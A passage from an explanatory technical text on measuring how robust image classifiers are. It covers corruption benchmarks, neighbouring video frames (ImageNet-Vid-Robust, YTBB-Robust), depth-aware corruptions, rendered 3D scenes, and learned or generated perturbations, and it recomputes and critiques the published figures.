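RobustBench ranks models by plain accuracy on corrupted images, not by mCE. Its documentation, as it stood on 22 May 2026, listed these leaders among the models available for download:

| Test set | Leading model | Year of paper | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | DeiT-Base, a vision transformer | 2022 | 81.38% | 67.55% |
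| CIFAR-10-C | a set of compressed WideResNets | 2021 | 96.56% | 92.78% |
| CIFAR-100-C | a set of compressed WideResNets | 2021 | 79.93% | 71.08% |

A standard ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 39.48% on ImageNet-C, and the best ResNet-50 on the list reaches 53.28%. AlexNet has an accuracy of 21.12%, which agrees with the average error of 78.9% calculated from Hendrycks and Dietterich's figures.

The newest paper on RobustBench's ImageNet-C list dates from April 2022, though Croce and colleagues note that the full online ranking holds a few more models than the documentation. A separate public table, *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C*, ranks published results by mCE. DINOv2, a large vision transformer from April 2023, led a June 2026 copy of that table with an mCE of 28.2. RobustBench's leader has an error of 32.45%, and dividing that by AlexNet's 78.9% gives an mCE of roughly 41, which is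 much worse. The best known result is therefore missing from RobustBench, which ranks only the models submitted to it.

The lists also differ in which models they include. The ranking on ImageNet-C's own project page is limited to ResNet-50 networks trained on the standard ImageNet training set, so a difference between two entries comes from the training method. The table that DINOv2 leads mixes architectures and marks models that used extra training data, as DINOv2 and the runner-up did. The third-placed model, the best without extra data, has an mCE of 31.4. Extra data makes such scores harder to interpret because, as *LAION-C* (2025) points out, large web image collections already contain blur and JPEG artefacts.

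## Testing with neighbouring video frames

Neighbouring video frames are natural perturbations of each other, because the image changes while the correct label nearly always stays the same. A camera running at 30 frames a second captures the same scene 30 times, and between frames the hand holding it shakes, a dog turns its head, the light changes and compression discards different details. Researchers therefore don't have to decide which effects to imitate or how strong to make them, as they do when writing a corruption algorithm.

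A trained network gives the same output for the same frame, so if its prediction changes, the frame must have changed. *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating* (2022) examines three causes of such changes: motion blur, lossy compression, and lighting. Fluorescent lamps, for example, flicker 120 times a second, too fast for most people to notice.

Engineers often run still-image models on video, one frame at a time. Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Video Models*, explain that image datasets are more varied and easier to obtain than video datasets, and that image models need far less computing power and memory to train. But when these models run on video, their predictions flicker, changing from frame to frame while the scene barely changes. Shankar and colleagues cite a US accident report on a self-driving test car that hit and killed a pedestrian, in which flickering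 classifications reportedly played a part.

A system can smooth its predictions over several frames, but it has to wait for them. At 30 frames a second, four more frames take 133 milliseconds, and a car at 100 km/h travels 3.7 metres in that time. So the reliability of single frames still matters, and two groups set out to measure it in 2019.

### Ten neighbours and a conditional score

Gu and colleagues used YouTube-BoundingBoxes, a public collection of 380,000 clips from 210,000 videos. Each clip lasts 15 to 20 seconds and shows an object in an ordinary setting, without editing. Their procedure had four steps:

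1. They divided the videos into training, validation and test sets and drew one random frame from each of many separate shots. These anchor frames, 56,209 in all, fall into 23 classes of very unequal size.
2. They took five frames before each anchor and five after it, at 15 frames a second. The nearest neighbours are 67 milliseconds from the anchor and the farthest 333.
3. They trained classifiers on the training anchors and kept all neighbouring frames for the evaluation.
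4. For each time gap, they took the test anchors that a classifier got right and counted how often it also got the neighbour right. The average over the five gaps is its robustness score.

The third step is to train the classifiers on the anchors. Without this training, ImageNet classifiers lost 27% accuracy on average when Gu and colleagues applied them to this task, because YouTube frames differ from the photographs in ImageNet. The test would then mix that loss with the effect of small changes between frames. Gu and colleagues trained 12 network designs on the anchors, both from scratch and by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a network that has already learned from ImageNet. The models trained from scratch reached accuracies of 72.5% to 80.4%, and the fine-tuned ones reached 83.9% to 88.7%.

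The score in the fourth step is conditional accuracy, P[f(x′) = y | f(x) = y], where x is the anchor, x′ a neighbour and y the true label. Subtracting accuracy on the neighbours from accuracy on the anchors, as one can do with corrupted and clean images in synthetic tests, can miss errors because a neighbour is on average no harder to classify than its anchor. Suppose a model classifies 850 of 1,000 anchors correctly. On the neighbours, it gets 25 of those 850 wrong but 25 of the other 150 right. Its accuracy is 85% on both sets, so subtraction gives a loss of zero even though 50 predictions have changed. Conditional accuracy is 825/850, or 97.1%, which reflects the 25 new errors. It ignores the 25 new correct predictions, so it still understates how often the model's predictions change.

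Conditional accuracy fell as the gap between frames grew, as expected. Gu and colleagues also tried six training techniques, with 25 settings for each. None improved the score for all 12 network designs, but some helped particular ones. Weight decay, which discourages large parameters, added 1.2% for ResNet-152, and a technique that penalises large output scores added 1.3% for VGG19. These gains are useful because the typical loss was only around 3%, but nobody could have predicted which technique would help which network.

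### Checking that the frames look alike

Two frames a third of a second apart can differ a great deal if the camera swings or the animal runs behind a tree. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Framework for Natural Perturbations from Videos*, therefore had people check every frame. They began with ImageNet-Vid, a collection of videos labelled with 30 classes of object, and added a subset of Gu and colleagues' anchors when they revised the paper as *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*

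One anchor frame was drawn at random from each video, and the ten frames before it and the ten after it were taken as candidates. Four expert annotators then reviewed the candidates.

YouTube-BoundingBoxes has one label per frame, at one frame per second, even when several objects are in view. The annotators therefore first added any missing labels to its anchors. They then compared each anchor with one candidate at a time and recorded whether the label was right and whether the two images were similar. Their instructions were to reject a pair for significant motion, for a significant change in background or blur, or for a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, that was visible in only one frame. They saw pairs rather than whole clips because people watching a sequence can miss large changes, an effect psychologists call change blindness.

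Annotators could answer "unsure". They then reviewed together every pair that any of them had marked as unsure, dissimilar or wrongly labelled, and kept it as similar only if a strict majority agreed. If all four voted and the vote was tied, they discarded the frame.

| | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor frames reviewed | 1,314 | 2,467 |
| Anchor frames kept | 1,109 (84%) | 2,030 (82%) |
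| Frame pairs reviewed | 26,029 | 45,631 |
| Frame pairs kept | 21,070 (81%) | 36,827 (81%) |

The two datasets together have 3,139 anchors, with a median of 20 similar frames per anchor. The published total of 57,897 images equals the number of pairs kept, so it seems to leave out the anchors.

To test ordinary ImageNet classifiers on these frames, Shankar and colleagues mapped the 1,000 ImageNet classes to the broader video classes using WordNet, a dictionary database that arranges nouns by kind. A prediction of "beagle" is correct if the frame shows a dog. If a frame shows several labelled objects, a prediction that matches any of them is correct.

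### Scoring each anchor by its worst frame

The score is pm-k accuracy, with k = 10 in the main experiments:

pm-k accuracy = 1 − (1/N) × Σᵢ max over b in Nₖ(aᵢ) of L(f(b), yᵢ)

Here N is the number of anchors, aᵢ is an anchor with label yᵢ, and Nₖ(aᵢ) is the set of similar frames among the k before and k after it. L is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The maximum is 1 if the model misclassifies any frame in the set, so an anchor counts as correct only if the model classifies the whole set correctly.

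The table gives results for ResNets, with the drops recalculated from the accuracies. The last column is the worst-frame accuracy divided by the anchor accuracy. If the anchor counts as one of its own similar frames, this ratio is the share of correctly classified anchors whose other similar frames are all classified correctly too.

| Dataset | Model | Anchor accuracy (%) | Worst-frame accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Correct anchors that survive (%) |
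|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 67.5 | 52.5 | 15.0 | 78 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | ResNet-50, fine-tuned on video | 80.8 | 65.7 | 15.1 | 81 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | ResNet-152, fine-tuned on video | 84.8 | 70.2 | 14.6 | 83 |
| YTBB-Robust | ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 57.0 | 43.8 | 13.2 | 77 |
| YTBB-Robust | ResNet-50, fine-tuned on video | 91.4 | 82.0 | 9.4 | 90 |
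| YTBB-Robust | ResNet-152, fine-tuned on video | 92.9 | 84.7 | 8.2 | 91 |

With 1,109 anchors, the 95% confidence interval around each ImageNet-Vid-Robust accuracy is about three percentage points either way, so a one-point difference between two accuracy drops means little.

Shankar and colleagues report median accuracy drops of 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 on YTBB-Robust. Their full results give a similar median for ImageNet-Vid-Robust, 17.0 points over 45 models, but are hard to reconcile with the figure for YTBB-Robust. In the appendix to the 2019 version, 58 of the 60 models lose more than 10 points on YTBB-Robust, and the median is about 15. The 10-point figure may come from the paper's short list of representative models, which has a median of about 10. A reasonable typical value for an ImageNet classifier of that period is 15 points on both datasets, or slightly more.

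The fine-tuned ResNet-152 lost 14.0 points of accuracy on the median class of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, about as much as on the whole dataset, so a few difficult classes, such as lions and monkeys, do not explain the drop.

Because pm-k accuracy uses the worst frame for each model separately, two models may fail on different frames. Shankar and colleagues therefore also tested all models on the same frame for each anchor, choosing the neighbour that the most models misclassified. The accuracy loss was smaller than under pm-k but still substantial. So some frames are hard for many models, and the rest of the pm-k loss comes from failures particular to each model.

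### Why one study found 3% and the other 15 points

Shankar and colleagues put the loss in Gu and colleagues' experiment at around 3%, a fifth of the loss in their own. The length of video doesn't explain the difference, because ten frames at 30 frames a second and five frames at 15 both cover a third of a second on either side of the anchor.

The main reason is that conditional accuracy measures how often one neighbour at a given distance fails, whereas pm-10 accuracy depends on whether any of about 20 neighbours does. For example, if a classifier gets ten anchors right but misclassifies 6 of their 200 neighbours (20 per anchor), conditional accuracy is 97% however the errors are spread. Pm-10 accuracy is 90% if all six errors belong to one anchor, but 40% if they belong to six different anchors.

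Part of the contrast, though, comes from comparing different models. The 15-point figure is for a ResNet-50 that was never trained on video frames, while Gu and colleagues trained all their models on their own video frames. The closest match in the table, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 on YTBB-Robust, loses 9.4 points. Changing the scoring method therefore raises the loss from 3% to about 10%.

The drop is much smaller than it would be if neighbouring frames failed independently. If each of 20 neighbours failed independently 3% of the time, all of them would be correct for only 0.97²⁰ of the anchors, or 54%. If an anchor's neighbours always failed together, all of them would be correct for 97% of anchors. The fine-tuned networks' figures on YTBB-Robust are 90% and 91%, which is what three or four independent neighbours would give, so errors must cluster in the same videos.

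The 3% comes from unreviewed frames, so the true rate on similar frames may be lower. Even at 1%, independent failures would leave only 82% of the anchors intact. The rate would have to be below 0.5% for independent failures to explain the observed 91%.

Clustering means that most clips are free of errors, but it also makes the obvious remedy, a majority vote over several frames, less effective. If frames failed independently at a rate of 3%, a majority vote over five frames would be wrong about once in 4,000 anchors. When the five frames fail together, the majority is wrong too. A tester who plans to smooth predictions should measure the error rate after smoothing, on real sequences, because neither of the two scores measures it.

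### Training on video

Fine-tuning on video frames made the networks much more accurate. ResNet-50 gained 13.3 points on the anchors of ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 34.4 on those of YTBB-Robust. Shankar and colleagues stress that the drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust barely changed, going from 15.0 to 15.1 points. However, the share of correct anchors that survive, shown in the last column of the table, rose slightly, from 78% to 81%. On YTBB-Robust it rose from 77% to 90%, so fine-tuning clearly made predictions on that dataset steadier as well as more accurate.

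Shankar and colleagues also tried training directly for the worst case. They minimised the largest loss among neighbouring frames with the same label, rather than the loss on each frame as in ordinary fine-tuning. Adversarial training similarly uses the worst change within a norm ball. The drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust shrank from 15.1 to 6.4 points, and they call the method promising.

This network, however, classified only 36.2% of the anchors correctly, 44.6 points fewer than after ordinary fine-tuning, and its worst-frame accuracy was 29.8%. Of the anchors it got right, 82% stayed correct across all neighbouring frames, against 81% for the ordinary version. Its smaller drop in accuracy is therefore mostly due to having less accuracy to lose. Training with synthetic noise or against attacks did not close the gap between anchor and worst-frame accuracy either.

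### Losing the object altogether

A classifier names what is in a picture, while a detector also draws a box around each object. A robot steering past an obstacle may need the box more than the name. Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. A box counts only if it overlaps the true one enough. For the worst-frame version, Shankar and colleagues replaced each anchor with the similar frame that had the lowest average precision. They also scored localization, which requires the right box but not the right name.

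| Detector | Detection, anchor | Detection, worst frame | Drop | Localization, anchor | Localization, worst frame | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 62.8 | 48.8 | 14.0 | 76.6 | 64.2 | 12.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 63.1 | 50.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 | 66.3 | 11.5 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | 79.4 | 63.7 | 15.7 | 80.9 | 70.3 | 10.6 |

(R-FCN ran on a smaller set of videos, so its scores are not comparable with the other two.)

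Detectors' localization scores fall by 10.6 to 12.4 points on neighbouring frames. Sometimes a detector locates the animal correctly but mislabels it, for example calling a fox a sheep, but if that were the usual failure, these scores would hardly fall. In many of the worst frames the detector misses the object or puts the box in the wrong place, so a system that relied on boxes alone would gain little protection from flicker.

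Training with bounding boxes did not make the predicted labels much more stable. Shankar and colleagues used the first detector as a classifier by taking the label of its most confident box, and its accuracy fell from 77.6% to 65.4%. This 12.2-point drop is smaller than the fine-tuned ResNet-50's drop of 15.1 points, but the difference is within the margin of error.

### What the review was worth

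Looking at 71,660 pairs for ten seconds each would take about 200 hours, not counting any joint discussion. To see what the review had changed, Shankar and colleagues tested the fine-tuned ResNet-152 on the frames before and after it.

| Dataset | Frames | Anchor accuracy (%) | Worst-frame accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | before review | 80.3 | 64.1 | 16.2 |
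| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | after review | 84.8 | 70.2 | 14.6 |
| YTBB-Robust | before review | 88.1 | 78.1 | 10.0 |
| YTBB-Robust | after review | 92.9 | 84.7 | 8.2 |

(The paper prints drops of 14.4 and 8.9 after review, which do not match its own accuracies.)

Review raised both accuracies by between 4.5 and 6.6 points but reduced the drop by less than two points. Shankar and colleagues conclude that the failures come from a lack of robustness rather than large differences between frames, and the figures support this conclusion. Even the small reduction may be partly due to removing a fifth of the neighbours, which gives a model fewer chances to fail. Shankar and colleagues fairly criticise Gu and colleagues for using unreviewed frames, but for this network the lack of review would have changed the result only modestly. A company that cannot pay for 200 hours of checking can still learn a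 good deal from raw frames if it treats the accuracies as several points too low.

The labels of YouTube-BoundingBoxes are a more serious concern. The annotators corrected the labels of 834 of the 2,030 anchors they kept, or 41%, mostly because a second object had no label. For example, a clip of someone riding a bicycle might be labelled only "bicycle". A model that answers "bicycle" for the anchor and "person" for the next frame is right both times, but this counts as a failure under the original labels. Correcting the anchor labels and copying them to the neighbouring frames removes such cases, and this part of the review takes far less time than comparing pairs.

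### Compression, frame rates and rare classes

The mp4 files in ImageNet-Vid contain i-frames, which are complete in themselves; p-frames, which borrow content from earlier frames; and b-frames, which borrow from both earlier and later ones. If a network failed mainly on one of these types, the worst frame would usually be of that type, and a worst-frame score would measure the effects of compression instead of changes in the scene. To check for this, Shankar and colleagues left out each type in turn and tested the fine-tuned ResNet-152 again.

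| Frames used | Anchors left | Anchor accuracy (%) | Worst-frame accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,109 | 84.8 | 70.2 | 14.6 |
| Without i-frames | 1,104 | 84.7 | 70.3 | 14.4 |
| Without p-frames | 415 | 83.9 | 73.7 | 10.2 |
| Without b-frames | 699 | 85.4 | 73.2 | 12.2 |

They conclude that compression does not account for much of the sensitivity, but the experiment does not quite establish this. Leaving out the p-frames cuts the drop by nearly a third. This might be because p-frames cause errors, or only because each anchor then has fewer neighbours that could be misclassified. Removing the same number of frames at random and comparing the results would distinguish between the two explanations. Someone whose cameras deliver uncompressed images should run that comparison before relying on scores from compressed video.

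The same value of k also covers different lengths of time in different clips. ImageNet-Vid's videos run at 9 to 59 frames a second, so ten frames can last from 0.17 to 1.1 seconds. However, 89% of the dataset runs at 25, 29 or 30 frames a second. The drops in those three groups were 14.0, 12.8 and 16.6 points, close enough that frame rate probably has little effect on the overall result. A new test would be cleaner if it fixed the time window, as Gu and colleagues did by sampling at 15 frames a second.

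Shankar and colleagues count 30 kinds of object in one dataset and 22 in the other, compared with ImageNet's 1,000. Some classes also have very few examples. YTBB-Robust has four anchors that show a zebra, so one error changes the zebra score by 25 percentage points. The benchmarks can compare models overall, but they are of little use for measuring how often a system fails to recognise a particular kind of object, which would require filming that object.

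### Later models and newer tests of flicker

The latest readily available scores on these two datasets date from 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, and compared it with two other large models. Zero-shot CLIP needs no labelled examples and picks the class whose written description best fits the image. The linear probe is the same network with a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels. Each entry gives the accuracy on the anchors, then on the worst frames, with the drop in brackets.

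| Model | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| FixResNeXt-101 | 85.8 → 72.2 (13.6) | 68.9 → 57.7 (11.2) |
| Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 | 88.0 → 82.1 (5.9) | 67.7 → 63.5 (4.2) |
| CLIP, linear probe | 89.1 → 77.2 (11.9) | 68.7 → 63.1 (5.6) |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 95.3 → 89.2 (6.1) | 95.2 → 88.5 (6.7) |

Shankar and colleagues added zero-shot CLIP to the final 2021 version of their paper and found it much more accurate and more robust than anything else they had tested. They had not tested Noisy Student, a network trained partly on a very large set of unlabelled images, which loses fewer points of accuracy than CLIP on both datasets. The two models are about equal in the share of correctly classified anchor frames that still count as correct when neighbouring frames are included, at 93% to 94%.

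The two CLIP rows also show how much the list of classes matters. The underlying network is the same, yet its anchor accuracy on YTBB-Robust is 68.7% with ImageNet's classes and 95.2% when it can choose among the video classes directly. A large part of what looks like poor recognition in the ImageNet models must be a mismatch of vocabulary. (One of the YouTube classes, the skateboard, does not exist in ImageNet at all.)

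In 2021, zero-shot CLIP scored above 88% on the worst frames, which left some room for improvement on the benchmarks, but not much. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures don't represent current ones.

Flicker is still a problem, and much of the recent work on it concerns detectors and models that label every pixel. *Albireo* (2026) describes "detector flicker", in which a detector finds an object in one frame and misses it in the next because of partial occlusion, blur, or a change in lighting or size. It continues to report the object for up to two missed detections, at a position predicted from its earlier movement. An isolated bad frame does little harm to such a system, but three in a row do a lot, so a test should measure how long each failure lasts. Neither pm-k accuracy nor conditional accuracy measures this.

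*Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) tests three labelling methods on drone footage and finds that between 15.7% and 29.5% of pixels change label from one sampled frame to the next. Some of these changes may be correct, because the drone is moving and the same pixel may show a roof in one frame and a road in the next. For one of the methods, the study therefore used depth measurements and the camera's known position to match points on the ground instead of pixels. Averaged over five scenes, the share of changed labels fell only from 30.3% to 26.2%, so the camera's movement explained about an eighth of the changes. Without this matching, human reviewers would have had to identify those changes.

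*TorchQL* (2023) describes a way of searching a model's predictions for violations of common sense, and applies it to a classifier for wildlife cameras. A sequence of frames usually shows a single animal, so if the classifier names two species within one sequence, at least one answer is probably wrong. *TorchQL* also finds empty frames without relying on the labels, by comparing the pixels of consecutive frames and looking for those in which nothing moves. Such rules miss an animal that the classifier misnames the same way in every frame, but they can be applied to every clip a camera has recorded.

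That blind spot becomes dangerous when a model is trained for stability. Dutson and colleagues study a penalty that adds the errors in a sequence to λ times the changes between consecutive predictions, where λ sets the importance of stability. If three frames have the true labels cat, dog, cat, predicting them correctly gives a penalty of 2λ for the two changes, while repeating "cat" gives a penalty of 1 for the single error. Repeating "cat" therefore has the lower penalty when λ exceeds ½. If the labels are cat, dog, dog, correct predictions give a penalty of λ and repeating "cat" gives 2, so repeating has the lower penalty only when λ exceeds 2.

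Dutson and colleagues prove that these two cases mark the general limits when errors and changes are measured by a norm. If λ is below ½, a perfectly accurate model cannot lower its penalty by departing from the truth. If λ exceeds the number of frames minus one, a model that repeats its first answer in every frame always has the lowest penalty. Using a stability score alone corresponds to an infinite λ, so, like flip probability, the score means little without accuracy.

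"Temporal consistency" can also refer to whether a model understands the order of events. *What's the Catch?* (2026) tests this by checking whether models that take both images and text can detect a swap of two consecutive frames. In the main setting they generally did little better than chance, although they reliably detected a frame of pure noise. A classifier that handles one frame at a time has no access to the order, but its predictions could still be perfectly steady across neighbouring frames.

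## Testing with rendered scenes and generated images

Video captures real changes in viewpoint, light and background, but several usually change at once, and a tester can't film the same moment again in thicker fog. A software filter can change one condition and hold the rest fixed, but it works on a flat image with no depth information. Real fog hides a distant hill more than a nearby tree, and a camera moving sideways blurs near objects more than far ones, but the filters in ImageNet-C don't vary with distance. A flat image also has no pixels for the far side of a mug, the wall hidden behind it, or the shadow it would cast if the lamp moved.

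To produce such changes, a tester has to add the missing information, and there are three main ways of doing so.

| Method | What the tester needs | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption computed from depth | a photograph and an estimate of the distance to each point in it | fog, focus, motion blur |
| Full rendering | 3D models of objects and scenes | viewpoint, light, background, size, surface, occlusion |
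| Learned variation | example images of the change, or a generator that follows text | whatever the examples or the text describe |

### Fog and blur that depend on distance

Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, combine a photograph with a depth map, which gives the distance d(x) to whatever is visible at each pixel x. They compute fog with a standard optical formula:

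I(x) = R(x)t(x) + A(1 − t(x)), where t(x) = exp(−βd(x))

R is the clean image, I is the foggy image, and A is the light that the fog scatters towards the camera. The factor t is the share of an object's light that reaches the camera, and β sets the thickness of the fog. With β at 0.05 per metre, 61% of the light from a car 10 metres away reaches the camera, compared with 8% from a car 50 metres away.

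To simulate focus blur, the software splits the scene into layers by distance, blurs each layer according to its distance from the layer in focus, and recombines them. To simulate motion blur, it turns the photograph into a 3D point cloud, renders the cloud from several positions along a camera path, fills the gaps that appear behind near objects, and merges the views.

Some of the benchmark's 20 corruptions (shadows, new viewpoints and objects hiding one another) need a full 3D model of the scene, not just a depth map. With a 3D model, the software can move the camera until a plant covers a chosen share of a fridge. One image model that outlines objects did as well as before until half the fridge was hidden, but it got steadily worse at outlining a couch as more of the couch was hidden.

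Where a corruption had a flat counterpart in ImageNet-C, Kar and colleagues also set each severity level so that both versions had the same average SSIM, a common measure of the similarity between two images. A higher error on the depth-aware version therefore does not simply come from a stronger blur, at least by that measure.

ImageNet has no depth maps, so they used MiDaS, a network that estimates depth from a single photograph. To see what the estimates cost, they corrupted 1,280 images from a dataset with known depth, once with the true values and once with the estimated ones. A test model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. (This model predicted which way each surface faces, as did most models in the study. Classification was a smaller part of it.)

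The classification benchmark, ImageNet-3DCC, uses mCE and ranks models much as ImageNet-C does, with some exceptions. ANT, the method that trains on learned noise, beat AugMix on ImageNet-C but only matched it on ImageNet-3DCC, and adding AugMix to DeepAugment helped much less than it did on ImageNet-C.

Kar and colleagues correlated the surface model's errors under different corruptions. The average correlation was 0.32 between two flat corruptions, 0.28 between two depth-aware ones, and 0.30 between one of each. They take this as evidence that their depth-aware set is more diverse, but the differences are tiny. Depth-aware corruptions are still worth adding to a test, because the errors they cause differ from those under a flat corruption about as much as errors under two flat corruptions differ from each other.

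### Changing one thing in a rendered scene

With full rendering, the tester builds the scene on a computer and decides everything in it. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) provides software for this. The user supplies 3D models of objects, a set of surroundings, and a list of controls, which are properties to vary, such as pose, zoom, surface texture and background. A search rule picks combinations of settings, the rendering program Blender draws them, and the software records whether the classifier was right. The score is accuracy at each setting of a control.

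This lets a tester trace a failure to one factor. In an invented example, a tester renders 100 different mugs in each of five scenes.

| Scene (invented results) | Background | Light | Camera | Mugs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | plain | bright | from the side | 92 |
| 1 | kitchen | bright | from the side | 88 |
| 2 | plain | dim | from the side | 90 |
| 3 | plain | bright | from above | 61 |
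| 4 | kitchen | dim | from the side | 52 |

Scene 3 differs from the control only in camera position, so that change explains why the classifier recognizes 31 fewer mugs. The classifier recognizes 4 fewer when only the setting changes to a kitchen and 2 fewer when only the light is dimmed. If these two losses added up, it would recognize 86 mugs in scene 4, which combines both changes. It recognizes 52, so it has a particular problem with dim kitchens, which testing one factor at a time would not find.

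Leclerc and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet generally recognised a rendered orange at double zoom, but did not at that zoom in one sunlit mountain landscape.

Their most instructive experiment investigated why accuracy on a coffee mug fell whenever the inside of the mug was visible. They suspected that the network relied on the presence of coffee, which appears in most ImageNet photographs of mugs. To test this, they filled the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee and rendered each mixture from the same set of viewpoints. The prediction stayed the same for every liquid at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. The network was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, and more water or milk shifted its predictions towards "bucket", "cup" and "pill bottle". Since only the liquid changed at a given viewpoint, it must have caused the change of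 label. The experiment took one person less than a day.

They also covered household objects and fruit with the skins of seven animals, such as zebra and crocodile. On images that the network had previously classified correctly, accuracy fell by 90% to 95%, and the predicted label tended to match the skin. Objects like a crocodile-skin teapot rarely appear in real photographs, so this result is more useful for understanding how the network recognises things than for estimating how often it would fail in use.

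### Every combination, or one factor at a time

*PUG* (2023), from a team at Meta, provides ready-made images rendered with the Unreal Engine, software for making video games. PUG: Animals contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four surface textures and four camera angles. In ordinary photo collections, pictures with different backgrounds usually show different animals too. PUG: Animals shows the same elephant on a road and in a museum, so if a classifier recognises it only on the road, the change of background caused the error.

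Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computing time. PUG: Animals has 215,040 images, which at about one second each would take one graphics processor about 60 hours. The team used 64 processors and finished in about an hour. PUG: ImageNet, which covers 724 objects from 151 ImageNet classes, instead changes one factor at a time from a default scene. This kept the set to 88,328 images, but it can't reveal problems like the dim kitchen, which appear only when factors are combined.

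The table shows top-1 accuracy for four of the 11 models tested in 2023. Each of the last four columns averages over all settings of one factor.

| Model | ImageNet photographs (%) | Size (%) | Texture (%) | Background (%) | Light (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
| Swin transformer | 83.6 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| ViT-Base, trained on a larger ImageNet | 84.3 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 26.6 | 4.1 |
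| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 33.0 | 4.3 |

Accuracy on the altered scenes should be compared with accuracy in the default scene, which the table leaves out. The 52-point gap in the first row between ResNet-50's accuracy in the first column and its accuracy with changed backgrounds doesn't isolate the effect of the background, because the first column comes from photographs of all 1,000 classes and the others come from renderings of 151. A tester can work out the default-scene accuracy from the released files, which include that scene and list the settings of every image.

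Another problem with the light column is that the team tested lighting in an opera house but most other factors on bare salt flats. Six of the seven lights were strongly coloured, so the score of 13.6% mixes the effect of green or purple light with the effect of the opera house. Comparing the coloured lights with the white one in the same room would separate the two effects.

Comparisons between models are more reliable because all of them were tested on the same images. Swin did better than ViT-Base on every factor, despite slightly lower accuracy on photographs.

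### Learning the change from examples

Some changes are hard to describe in a formula or build in a 3D program but easy to photograph. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs of images, one of which is a perturbed version of the other. They train a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns to express the difference between the two as a short list of numbers z, and to apply such a list to a new image. If g is the part that applies it, the learned set of perturbations of an image x is

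S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

This limit applies to z rather than to the pixels, though it resembles the norm ball of an ordinary attack. A small change in z can alter the lighting across a whole room.

A learned set might miss real perturbations or contain many unreal ones, so Wong and Kolter test for both. They first search the set for the closest match to a real perturbed image, which left an average error of 0.005 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. A set containing every possible image would have zero error on this test, so they also draw z at random and measure how far the result is from the real perturbed image. That error averaged 0.029. Neither test measures whether the label is still right, so a person has to judge that.

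They then used the set to train and test classifiers. They trained the generator on 12 CIFAR-10 corruptions at the highest severity and kept three others only for testing. To measure worst-case accuracy, they searched the learned set for a z that makes the classifier fail.

| Training images | Clean (%) | 12 known corruptions (%) | 3 new corruptions (%) | Worst case, ε = 3.9 (%) | Worst case, ε = 10.2 (%) |
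|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| The corrupted images themselves | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random samples from the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Worst cases from the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

(The paper's text contrasts 66% with 17.8%, but these belong to different values of ε. At 3.9, the fair comparison is 66.1% with 37.2%.)

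The last two models have an advantage in the worst-case columns because the same generator produced their training images and the test images. The gain on new corruptions, from 85.0% to 89.9%, is smaller but more convincing.

A second experiment gives another reason for caution, because a test with generated images gave the higher score to the network that did worse on real photographs. Wong and Kolter trained a generator on photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 kinds of lighting, and applied it to the task of labeling the material at every pixel. On real photographs under varied light, a network trained directly on such photographs scored 45.2%, and one trained on the generator's worst cases scored 41.7%. In the hardest test made with the generator, the first network scored 27.1% and the second scored 35.4%.

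Matched pairs of images are often unavailable, since nobody can photograph the same street at the same moment with and without snow. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) instead learn a "model of natural variation", G(x, δ), from unlabelled images, for example by training a network to translate clear scenes into snowy ones, with δ controlling how the snow looks. In adversarial training, they replace the usual x + δ with G(x, δ), so the classifier learns from the most difficult snow rather than the most difficult pixel noise.

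On some subsets of ImageNet-C, this method raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points over other methods. It requires knowing in advance which change to prepare the classifier for, because the generator needs examples of that change. But Robey and colleagues found that a generator trained on one dataset could help on another, and that two generators could be combined to prepare a classifier for two changes at once.

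### Asking an image generator for a new background

Text-to-image generators can depict a particular change without examples of it. *ImageNet-D* (2024) describes a test set made with one such generator, Stable Diffusion. Each prompt names an object and a background, material or texture, and a classifier's score is its accuracy on the resulting images.

The researchers made the final set deliberately hard by running several existing classifiers on all the generated images and keeping only the images that every classifier got wrong. Those classifiers would therefore score zero on the set before any later clean-up, and using more classifiers to select images makes the set harder for new models too. The set helps find weaknesses that models share, but it can't show how often a classifier fails on unusual backgrounds because the easier images have been removed.

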